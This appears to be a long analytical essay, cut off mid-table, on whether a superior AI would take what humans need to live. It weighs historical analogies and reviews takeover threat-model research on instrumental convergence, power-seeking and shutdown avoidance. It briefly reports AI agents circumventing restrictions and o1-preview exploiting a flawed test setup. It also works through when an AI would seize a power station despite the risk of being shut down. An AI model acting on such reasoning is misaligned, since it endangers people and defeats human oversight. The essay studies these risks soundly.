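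Each of these models shows that its proposed cause would have been enough, given its assumptions, but they can't all be the main explanation. Competition probably did contribute, since the two groups wanted the same game and shelter. But Neanderthals numbered only in the thousands or tens of thousands, so the case is more relevant to what might happen after a rival had reduced people to a few scattered groups. Interbreeding is the gentlest of the three explanations, but humans couldn't interbreed with a machine.

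### Introduced species

People have carried thousands of species to places they could not have reached alone, which gives ecologists a far larger sample than the Neanderthals do. In 2003 the ecologist Mark Davis reviewed the evidence on whether competition from such newcomers drives native species extinct, and found very little sign that it does. Predators and diseases had done much more damage, mostly on islands and in lakes, where the natives had nowhere else to go. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species and roughly as many foreign ones that now grow wild, but botanists had counted only three native plants lost.

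The 2023 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, found that invasive species had contributed to 60% of recorded extinctions and had been the only driver in 16%. It also found that competition accounted for 24% of the recorded harm to native species and predation for 18%. These figures make invasive species sound more dangerous than Davis's findings do, but the two are compatible. The recorded harm includes every kind, most of it short of extinction, so competition can harm native species more often than predation does but drive them extinct far less often.

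Birds on islands show a similar pattern. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff uses data from Tim Blackburn and colleagues on how introduced mammals affected these birds in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a 2023 collection of historical comparisons for AI. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while plant-eaters had no measurable effect. Plant-eating mammals don't compete closely with most birds, so this is weak evidence about competition, but it suggests that a newcomer's way of life matters more than its arrival alone. In a footnote, Freitas-Groff remarks that competitive exclusion seems to have little empirical support.

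British squirrels are the best-known apparent exception. Red squirrels have vanished from most of England and Wales since Victorian landowners released American grey squirrels, which eat much the same food and digest acorns better. Many greys also carry a virus that is harmless to them but kills reds. Steven Rushton and colleagues estimated in 2006 that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where greys carried it. Competition alone might still have removed the reds, but much more slowly.

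This is only partly reassuring, because most introductions are less than 500 years old and a small competitive advantage can take thousands of years to have its full effect, as with Hardin's depositors. A more capable agent could also decide to clear the ground of everything else, which an introduced plant cannot do.

### Colonised peoples

When Europeans colonised the Americas and Australia, they displaced people as intelligent as themselves. The colonisers' advantages were weapons, ships, numbers and, above all, immunity to the diseases they brought. Both sides also depended on the same land and water, so their needs overlapped almost completely.

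Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the population of the Americas fell from about 60 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600. Disease was the largest cause, and it often arrived before the colonists did. But its effects are hard to separate from those of enslavement, hunger and displacement, because people in these conditions die of infections they might otherwise survive. On Hispaniola, a Spanish count in 1514 found only about 26,000 Taíno, far below even the lower estimates for 1492. The first recorded smallpox epidemic there began four years later, so forced labour, killing and the collapse of food production must have done much of the earlier harm, perhaps along with other diseases.

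Indigenous peoples in the United States, by contrast, survived the loss of most of their power to govern themselves and nearly all of a vital resource, their land. In 2021, Justin Farrell and colleagues compared these peoples' historical lands with what they hold today and found a reduction of nearly 99%. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans. In 2020, 9.7 million people reported being American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or together with another race, although part of the rise comes from more people choosing to say so. Governments left these peoples some land, often of poor quality, and many also came to live within the society that had taken the rest.

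The Beothuk of Newfoundland had no such arrangement. They lived on salmon, seals and seabirds, and mostly kept away from the Europeans. As fishermen and settlers took over the coast, the Beothuk retreated to the interior, which could not feed them through the year. Settlers killed some of them, and others died of tuberculosis. Shanawdithit, the last known Beothuk, died in 1829. Genetic studies suggest that descendants of some of their relatives live on in other groups, but the Beothuk no longer exist as a people. This is probably the closest case in the colonial record to extinction by competition, and it involved a group of perhaps several hundred to two thousand people who had nowhere else to go.

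In Tasmania, killing mattered more. Most estimates of the Aboriginal population in 1803, when the British settled, fall between 3,000 and 7,000. Sheep farmers spread across the best hunting grounds, and in the war that followed colonists killed an estimated 600 to 900 people, while Aboriginal fighters killed more than 200 colonists. Sealers had also abducted many women. The government exiled most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island, where disease killed the majority. In 1847 it brought back the remaining 47. When Truganini died in 1876, newspapers wrongly reported that her people had died out. Aboriginal women living with sealers on the Bass Strait islands had children and grandchildren. About 30,000 people in Tasmania identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in 2021, many of them descended from those families.

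In each of these places, whether any indigenous people survived depended not only on the colonisers' superiority but also on how many people there had been, whether some land remained, and whether the colonisers had a use for them or would live alongside them. The last factor is the least reassuring for humans facing a machine. Indigenous survivors could marry colonists, work for them and eventually appeal to laws and consciences that the two groups shared, and humans may not have all those options with a machine.

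### Estimates from reference classes

One way to use history is to treat AI as a new member of some group of past events, a "reference class", and start from how often things went badly in that group. Freitas-Groff does this for AI that surpasses humans in general. The results, which he calls rough, put the chance that such an AI causes human extinction by 2070 anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The share of human resources that it would control comes out much higher, between 5% and 60%. Here are his averages for the first 50 years after such an AI appears:

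| Reference class | Extinction or serious failure | Control or transformation |
|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species arrives | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.005% | |
| Earlier major inventions | 3.9% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 30.5% |
| Defects in consumer products | 2.3% | |
| Governments and companies, compared with individuals | | 20% |

The cells do not all measure the same thing. A faulty car is a poor comparison for extinction, and the 13.7% for inventions is a chance of transforming society, not a share of resources. A share of resources also differs from a chance of takeover, since people might still direct an AI that managed much of the economy. Despite these problems, the gap between the columns remains. Past newcomers, machines and institutions have taken over large shares of the world far more often than they have eliminated everyone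 else. Freitas-Groff places the risk of existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, between his two ranges.

The extinction figures depend heavily on choices that the data can't settle. The ordinary average across the classes is about 4%, more than a hundred times the geometric mean of about 0.03%, which gives less weight to the highest values. The 3.9% for inventions comes mostly from the starting assumption, because no invention has caused human extinction. With no extinctions in n cases, his rule gives 0.5 / (n + 1). Counting seven broad categories of threatening invention would give about 6%, and counting 81 separate inventions would give about 0.6%, roughly the range he reports.

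He gives the most weight to the arrival of a newly capable species. One objection is that the animals died of hunting and disease, which an AI might not cause. He replies that these are all cases of a species expanding into an ecosystem without regard for its neighbours, and that an AI might do the same. The comparison is a fair description of indifference but a less convincing source of numbers, because the rate at which spears killed mammoths has no clear bearing on how fast data centres might displace farms. He also thinks that figures based on other alleged extinction threats are too low for AI, since asteroids, for example, are not directed at anyone.

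### Rivals that leave each other alone

The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez, in *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?*, an entry in a 2023 essay contest on AI risk, reads the natural record much more hopefully. He observes that agents with conflicting goals usually reach an arrangement short of catastrophe. Some help each other, as when gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young. The wolves apparently keep other predators away and catch rodents more easily near the herd. Other agents avoid each other, as swimmers and jellyfish do. People could probably wipe out jellyfish with enough effort, but swimming somewhere else is easier. Most often, one agent ignores the other, as people ignore plankton.

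He then argues that greater capability should not change the odds, because it would make destroying humanity easier for an AI, but also make it easier to avoid people or cooperate with them. Destruction also tends to get harder as it proceeds, because desperate people fight back and small groups can do great harm. So we should expect the usual pattern to hold unless someone gives a reason it would not.

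Weaker competitors have often survived because their stronger rivals had limited power and reach. Wolves need monkeys to guard their food supply, people have no cheap replacement for all the bees, and nobody lives in the open sea, where jellyfish do. Such limits kept the stronger side from needing everything that the weaker side lived on. Where people have been able to use nearly all of a habitat, they often have. They now use about half of the world's habitable land, and the wildlife populations that researchers track have fallen by an average of 69% since 1970. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference can be deadly, and gives rainforest species as his example, but he counts it as a small part of the whole record. That count understates the danger of competition because it includes a huge number of species that never competed with people for anything.

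Resistance does not reliably make the stronger side keep away either. In Tasmania, Aboriginal attacks harmed the colonists, and in 1830 the government responded by sending about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the Aboriginal people out.

He is still right that greater capability alone does not make destruction the easier choice. In the equations, a more capable AI might have a lower α, if it could build in deserts or in space, or a much higher K2, if it could use any land for its own purposes. Claiming that these effects cancel out requires as much support as claiming that they don't.

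### Picking the analogy that suits the conclusion

There are so many precedents that a writer can easily start from a conclusion and choose a case that supports it. A writer who expects extinction mentions mammoths, one who doesn't mentions bees, and one who expects humans to lose their jobs first might choose horses after the tractor. Each analogy is accurate within limits, but a reader who hears only one can't tell how the other cases turned out.

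The same evidence can produce opposite answers, depending on which group, or reference class, the writer puts AI in. About half of all species of very large animals died out after humans spread across the world, which suggests that the arrival of a more intelligent species is a disaster for the rest. But humans are one of eight living species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no such extinctions caused by the other seven. The average is about 6% across all eight species, and about 0.1% across some 450 species of primate. Critics call the resulting arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps responding with a different class. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are still more plausible than others, and that it helps to see which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low number.

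A better procedure is to decide which features matter before looking at how each case ended. Judging from the equations and the historical cases, at least three seem to matter: how much the two sides' needs overlapped, whether the weaker side had somewhere else to go, and what actually caused the deaths.

| Case | Overlap in needs | Somewhere to go | Main cause of loss | What became of the weaker side |
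|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Nearly complete | For a few thousand years | Disputed | Gone, apart from some DNA |
| New Zealand's native plants | Large | Yes | Few losses | About 3 species in 2,000 lost |
| Island birds and introduced predators | Small | Often not | Predation | Extinction more likely with each predator |
| Native Americans in the United States | Complete for land | Small reservations | Disease, killing and displacement | Survived, with about 1% of their land |
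| Beothuk | Large on the coast | Only a poor interior | Loss of the coast, with killing and disease | Gone as a people |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | Complete for land | Islands | Killing, then disease in exile | Survived through a few families |

An AI does not fit neatly into any row. It needs no food or breathable air, so it might overlap with humans much less than Neanderthals did with *Homo sapiens*. But it needs energy and space for its machines, and sunlit land could supply both. It might also grow much larger than any past rival and leave people nowhere to go.

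## Judging whether a more capable agent would want what humans live on

Many people who fear extinction expect a more capable AI to want energy, materials and space without limit, whatever its final goal (what it wants for its own sake). Their reason is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as resources and self-preservation.

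Most of the objections concern the claim that an agent would keep taking resources until humans had too little to live on. That claim is much harder to establish than the usefulness of resources, which is easy to show.

### The argument in steps

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any advanced AI would have certain "basic drives", such as protecting itself and gathering resources, unless its designers deliberately counteracted them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis about means and ends. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in tax returns without feeling an urge to, because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. Bostrom lists five things that would be useful to an AI in the same way: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, becoming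 more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources.

He combines this with the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A system far cleverer than any human might care only about calculating digits of pi. Spelled out in full, the argument goes:

1. A more capable agent could have almost any final goal, including one that gives no weight to humans.
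2. Resources help with almost any goal.
3. The agent will therefore try to get resources whenever they are worth more to it than they cost.
4. It will always have a use for more.
5. The land and energy that humans live on are among the resources worth taking.
6. The agent is able to take them.
7. Nothing else that the agent wants outweighs the gain.
8. So the agent takes the resources that humans need.

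Many people stop working once they are comfortable, but Bostrom argues that an agent with advanced technology could always use more resources, because it could turn spare matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, backups and defences. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to protect it. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that it had counted correctly. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing that mattered to it. Expansion would also take little effort, because the agent would need to build only one spacecraft that could copy itself.

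Bostrom claims only that an agent calculating pi would have a reason "in many situations" to acquire unlimited resources and remove threats. An agent without technology that makes expansion easy, or one competing with others of similar power, might gain too little from further expansion to justify it. He also warns against relying on an agent that cooperates only because cooperation is useful, since it would stop at once if it came to expect more digits of pi from a world without humans.

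### A universe made of regions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* to work out when an agent would take resources from a place it did not care about. Their model universe consists of separate regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are possible only with enough resources, which include technology, and an action can use up resources or produce more. The agent's score is the total value it places on the final state of all the regions, and it always follows a plan with the highest possible score.

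The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score. We might expect it to ignore such a region, and some critics of Omohundro have argued that a powerful AI would ignore humans in this way. In the model it usually does not. The result depends on two quantities:

G = the best score it could reach elsewhere with the region's resources − the best score it could reach elsewhere without them

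D = the value it places on the region's best possible state − the value it places on the region's worst

Suppose that taking the resources eventually yields more than it uses, as solar panels eventually collect more energy than it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if G is greater than D, every best plan takes resources from the region. For an indifferent agent D is zero, so any gain is enough.

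The agent can therefore leave the region's resources alone only if taking them would use up more than it gains, or if G is no greater than D. Even then the region may not be safe, because the agent might still do better by taking the resources or rearranging the region. It is certain to leave the region untouched only if doing so scores higher than every alternative.

For example, suppose the agent's best score elsewhere is 1,000 without the region's resources and 1,020 with them, so G is 20. Suppose also that a stripped region is worth nothing to the agent, and that rearranging it would use up resources worth 5 points elsewhere.

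| Value of the region as it is | Value at its best (D) | Score if left alone | Score if stripped | Score if rearranged | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,020 | 995 | Strips it |
| 15 | 15 | 1,015 | 1,020 | 1,010 | Strips it |
| 30 | 30 | 1,030 | 1,020 | 1,025 | Leaves it alone |
| 10 | 30 | 1,010 | 1,020 | 1,025 | Rearranges it |

In the last two rows the agent cares equally about the region, but it leaves the region alone only when it already likes what is there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this danger with a toy world in which each region is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about.

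Suppose humans live in a region whose bits read 0110 and need exactly that pattern. The only other region reads 0000. If the agent cares only about the other region and cannot touch the human one, it does best by burning two bits there and using the energy to flip the other two, for a score of 2. If it can burn the four human bits, it can flip all four of the others and score 4. If it cares equally about both regions, it will burn three of the six 0s and flip the other three, which keeps the humans' 1s but destroys the pattern they need.

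For the real Earth, Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things. Burning those living things would yield only about ten days' worth of sunlight, so in the long run the agent would gain more from the sunlit land, which people need for crops. The larger supply of energy in space does not protect the Earth if the agent can profitably take both.

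In the model, the agent never has to choose between regions, because it acts in every region at every step. A real agent might have to choose where to build first. If solar farms on Earth delayed a more profitable project in the asteroid belt, the agent would have a reason to leave the Earth alone for a while, though not necessarily for ever.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits of their model. Its agent knows the result of every plan and maximises its score perfectly, which no real system can do. They expect a powerful system that only approximates this to strip the same regions if it can work out how, but they have not proved it. The model also has no good way to represent other agents of similar power. It does establish that an agent's indifference to humans would not protect them. Whether a real AI would be indifferent depends on what its makers build and how they train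 it, which the model leaves out.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

The best-known theorem in this debate is about keeping options open, and comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019). They studied agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. For example, if each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state for ever can expect 1/2, while an agent free to settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3.

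Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or carry on and then settle in state A or state B, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. We can assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three states in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these, and A or B gets it in the other four, so the best policy avoids shutdown for four of the six reward functions. If the agent had nine states to settle in instead of two, avoiding shutdown would be best for nine in ten reward functions.

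Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another set, and certain symmetry conditions hold, optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. Here "tend to" means that if you take any reward function and shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the shuffled versions will favour the larger set as the smaller one. In Pac-Man, for example, the game ends in a single final state if a ghost catches the player, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real score.

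The theorem does not cover farmland or anyone else's resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power disempowers other agents. The theorem applies only to most reward functions, and it gives every shuffle of the rewards equal weight, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. Even within the model, gaining power is sometimes a detour that isn't worthwhile under most reward functions.

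An optimal policy may also be a poor guide to how a trained system behaves. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) extended the work to agents that fall short of optimal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a further extension by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár to goals that an agent learns. They argue that if many goals fit an agent's training equally well, the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But *The Veto Variable* also notes that Turner has cautioned that reward is not what trained systems optimise, and it treats as an open question whether today's most advanced systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

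### Thorstad's three claims

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers have run three different claims together. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, names them as follows:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents achieve their goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

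He accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Few people would commit robbery, and even fewer want to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI agents would lack such restraints, and he finds that the leading arguments do not show this.

One of those arguments starts from misalignment, where an AI's goals differ from what its makers intended. Researchers have many small examples, such as a simulated agent that was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes and put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad replies that small errors do not lead to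 catastrophe by themselves, since a system that valued green tea slightly too much would also be misaligned. When he proposed Russell's plan to GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He expects systems that learn from a vast range of human writing to make fewer crude mistakes than simple game-playing agents.

The GPT-4o test is weak evidence, because a system can explain why an act is wrong and still do it. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents sometimes worked around restrictions or gained unauthorised access while carrying out assigned tasks. This shows that they can treat a limit as an obstacle, but not that they want resources in general or would take what people need to live.

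Thorstad makes three objections to using the theorem of Turner and colleagues as an argument for catastrophe. One is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. A tendency to avoid shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but it does not show that an AI would try. An agent could also seek power in order to save whales, since Turner and colleagues use "power" to mean a better position from which to achieve one's goals.

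Another objection is that designers could reverse the count by adding options. Suppose they replace the single shutdown state in the example above with eight harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different flocks of sheep. Thorstad calls this place Dreamland. The agent can now settle in any of ten states, and one of the harmless ones is best for eight reward functions in ten. It seems absurd that adding flocks of sheep would make an AI safe. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see that the flocks are much alike, and value them all about as much as shutdown, concedes that the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will value.

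Thorstad's last objection is about shuffling an agent's values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap the numbers on paper, but that does not mean he could easily have grown up with the opposite values. Training likewise makes some goals far more likely than others. This is a good reason not to read "most reward functions" as a probability. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They would apply their result to an arbitrary reward function only without other information, and they note that people do have other information about what designers want.

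### Random desires

An AI with random desires might not take resources. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what a perfectly rational, superintelligent agent called Sia would be likely to choose if we knew nothing about what she wants. He notes that a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he does not try to become one, because the time it would take matters more to him than the money. Similarly, if Sia only wanted to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would make her late.

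Gallow assumes that Sia is equally likely to want any possible outcome, and that how much she wants one outcome is independent of how much she wants another. In a single decision between two options, she is then equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options, she is somewhat more likely to choose one whose results are more certain. In his example, her chances of choosing each of three options are 38%, 33% and 29%. When she faces a series of decisions, she also tends to keep her present desires and to leave herself more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, technology or resources.

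Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is similarly mixed. He finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it may be of limited use for predicting what agents will do. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute even the bias towards keeping one's desires, arguing that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals.

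Gallow's result counts against calling catastrophe the default outcome, but it is hardly reassuring. He proves that in a single decision with n options, Sia has at least a 1 in 2^(n−1) chance of choosing any given one. If her three options are to take all the world's farmland, buy a little of it or leave it alone, the chance that she takes it all is at least 25%, and at most 50% because each of the other two options also has at least a 25% chance.

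His assumptions also make resources look less useful than they would be for many goals that people might give an AI. A random Sia may love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. An agent that wants paperclips prefers worlds with more of them, so almost anything that adds to its supply of steel helps it. Resources similarly help an agent that wants profits or scientific results. Developers build AI agents to achieve such results, so resources may be more useful for real goals than for random ones, though real goals may also include more restraint.

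### Agents without one overriding goal

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the picture of an AI devoted to a single goal. Living things must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them many values that guide them towards food and away from danger. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have no such history. They produce text for people and take their goals from users' requests. Heylighen concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, dominate or compete for resources, and that they absorb human values from their training text.

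He also thinks no real agent could work out how to maximise one overriding goal. Drawing on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, he argues that acting well in the world means keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. The number of combinations of these variables soon becomes too large for any computer to examine. Just 24 yes-or-no factors produce about 17 million combinations, and real situations have many more. In his view, this rules out the instrumental convergence scenario.

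His account of where language models get their goals is a good reason not to assume that they share the drives of animals. It is less reassuring about agents built from these models, because a user can ask an agent to make as much money as possible and leave it running. The argument from computing power is weaker, because an agent can see that more electricity would help without examining every possible future, just as companies buy land without being able to calculate the best possible plan.

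An agent can also do great damage without one overriding goal. Humans have the mixture of evolved values that Heylighen describes, but those values give other species little weight, and humans have taken over much of those species' habitat without any plan to exterminate them.

### One unrestrained agent among many

The strength of Thorstad's case depends partly on what he asks his opponents to prove. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a claim about "a wide range" of agents, but one agent might be enough to cause a disaster. Joe Carlsmith's version of the argument, which Thorstad quotes, requires only that some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Even if most AI agents were law-abiding, that would not protect people much if a single exception could take their land.

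Suppose that developers build 100 powerful agents, and that each has an independent 2% chance of lacking any restraint that would protect humans. The chance that at least one is unrestrained is then 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. People would therefore probably face an agent of the kind Thorstad considers unlikely, even if he is right about 98 agents in 100.

These chances may not be independent, though. If the 100 agents are copies of three models and all copies of a model share its goals, the figure falls to 1 − 0.98^3, or about 6%. But a failure would then produce dozens of unrestrained agents at once, and they might work together.

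An unrestrained agent would also have to overcome the other agents, which might detect it, refuse to help it or defend the land it wanted. An agent that expected this might not try. One unrestrained agent is therefore enough only if it gets far enough ahead of the others or if they don't oppose it. If each of the 100 independent agents has a 2% chance of being unrestrained and, if it is, a 5% chance of overcoming all opposition, the chance that at least one is unrestrained and succeeds is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%.

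These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. They show that an assessor would need to know how many independently designed agents there are, how often training fails to restrain one, and whether the others could stop it.

### Sliding from "useful" to "pursued at any cost"

The usual mistake is to show that an agent would benefit from resources and conclude that it would take them regardless of the consequences for itself or anyone else. Gallow points out that the phrase "the agent will be incentivised" makes this mistake easy because it can mean either that the agent would be better off with the resources or that trying to get them would be its best choice. People often give evidence for the first claim, which is weaker, and then rely on the second.

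Knowing that a resource would help an AI isn't enough to predict that the AI will seize it, because the attempt may be too risky. Suppose an AI wants only to design a better battery and has an 80% chance of success. The output of a nearby power station would raise that chance to 90%, but seizing the station carries a 30% risk that people will catch the AI and shut it down before it finishes. If it seizes the station, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, so it does better by leaving the station alone.

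The AI could still become a threat to the station without any change in its goal. If it becomes so capable that the risk of being caught falls to 5%, seizing the station gives it a 0.95 × 0.9 chance, or about 86%, which is better than 80%. The risk of being caught protects the station only while it is above about 11%. Below that, the AI would leave the station alone only if it also cared about the people who depend on the electricity, or if they could offer it something better.

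## Judging whether it would leave humans enough to live on

Once an agent holds effectively all power, fear of being caught or switched off no longer restrains it. Whether people live then depends on how much the agent wants them to live and how much it would lose by leaving them enough to live on. The people who have estimated this loss think it is tiny compared with what the agent would eventually control. They disagree about whether the agent would care about people even very slightly, and about whether such slight concern would keep anyone alive.

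### Total indifference

Nate Soares, who co-wrote the model in which an agent strips regions it does not care about, applies similar reasoning to the Earth in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He assumes an AI completely indifferent to humans and other sentient life. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that "we tend to die as a side effect". As in the model, the Sun's far larger supply of energy would not protect life on Earth, because the AI could use the energy in both. Any forests, crops and animals that it did not burn for fuel would freeze once it had surrounded the Sun with collectors or taken it apart.

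Living things would yield little energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a figure of 100 million joules per square metre, which means all life on land holds as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 40 millionths of a second. That energy would be worth having only at the start, before the AI had many collectors in space. Soares thinks an early boost could still matter, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and an AI that started sooner could reach more of them.

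His other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could threaten the first. He thinks taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them all while they tried to evade the monitoring.

This argument is less convincing once an agent holds all power. People would need chip factories and data centres to build a rival, and the agent could destroy those without killing the people directly, although most of the eight billion depend on modern technology for their food. The agent could also guard people. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, argued in the discussion under Soares's post that several superintelligent AI police for each person would not use much energy compared with that person's body. They could also run people's housing and machinery. Ten guards per person, using 100 watts each, would need about 2 parts in 100 trillion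 of the Sun's output.

### A gap in the collectors

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) sets out to refute only one argument, made by some optimists, that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute where Soares works, and the two hold similar views.

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R at a distance d. By the time sunlight gets that far, it has spread over a sphere of radius d. The share that the Earth intercepts is therefore

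πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,370 km and is 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up that share of the energy if it left a gap for the Earth.

Yudkowsky compares the AI to the businessman Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, yet Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

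Readers of the LessWrong copy of Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. One of them suggested a fairer comparison, in which Arnault takes over someone's company that makes $77 a year and makes billions from it. The founder asks Arnault to keep paying him the $77 so he won't starve, and Arnault might well agree. This comparison is fairer because people would also be asking to keep something they already have, sunlight. But it depends on our expecting Arnault to feel some sympathy for the founder, and Yudkowsky's point is that the size of a fortune makes no difference unless its owner wants to help.

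Mercury, Venus and Mars together have enough material to enclose the Sun in a shell about 4 millimetres thick at the Earth's distance, although one reader of Soares's post doubted that the solar system has enough. Blocking only the light that heads for the Earth would take far less. An AI would not find a better supply of energy nearby either. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun has the vast majority of the mass within 4 light-years, and that the next star is about 4.25 light-years away.

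It is harder to show that an AI would want all this energy rather than stop at a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky argues that companies profit from systems that work tenaciously on hard problems, so if one company built an AI that did very little, it or its competitors would build another. He cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into a program and steal a secret, but the program had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test setup and used it to start a new copy of the program that output the secret. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence within a task. It is much weaker evidence about whether an AI would want to enclose the Sun, though one AI with that goal would be enough if no other agent could stop it.

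### Heat from industry

Heat might kill people long before an AI enclosed the Sun. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who wrote the most detailed reply to Soares's post, thinks climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a more important and more plausible threat than a shell around the Sun.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and people use about 20 terawatts. If that use doubled nine times, it would reach 20 × 2^9, or about 10,000 terawatts, which is 8% of the absorbed sunlight. Another quarter of a doubling would bring it to 10%.

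A planet gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvin, which is measured from absolute zero. The Earth's surface now averages about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If its supply of heat grew by a tenth and nothing else changed, the average would rise to

288 × 1.1^(1/4), or about 295 kelvin

That is about 7 °C of warming, but warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground, which absorbs more sunlight. To allow for these effects, we can compare the industrial heat with the effect of carbon dioxide. A tenth of the absorbed sunlight is about 24 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C. Six times as much heat would warm it by about 18 °C if the climate kept responding in proportion, though it might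 not in conditions so different from today's.

Warming of 7 °C would badly damage farming, and warming of 18 °C would at times make much of the inhabited world too hot and humid for people to survive outdoors. After four more doublings, industrial heat would be 1.6 times the absorbed sunlight, and the fourth-power rule alone would put the average temperature at about 93 °C.

Nine doublings of energy use take more than 300 years at 2% growth a year, but only nine years if automated factories build more factories and double their energy use every year. An AI could therefore make the Earth uninhabitable just by continuing to build, even if it had no wish to harm people. The calculation applies to energy that comes from fuel or fusion, or is beamed from space. Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, but they take up land. An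 AI could avoid both problems by moving its industry into space, so the main disadvantage of sparing people is the time this would take.

### What restraint would cost

Christiano objects that Soares never says how much the AI would gain by killing people. He guesses the gain would be between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of it would come from avoiding delay, since keeping the Earth habitable would slow the AI's growth, probably by closer to a month than a year. He still thinks an AI takeover is quite likely to kill billions of people, but puts the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

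Ryan Greenblatt gives similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks keeping people physically alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that such a delay would reduce the resources AIs eventually control by well under a billionth.

The figure is so small because the Sun will shine for about another 5 billion years, or 60 billion months. An AI that had only the Sun and started using it a month late would lose about one part in 60 billion of the remaining energy. An AI that meant to settle other galaxies would also lose only a little by starting late, because those galaxies go out of reach over billions of years.

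| What the AI leaves or provides | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
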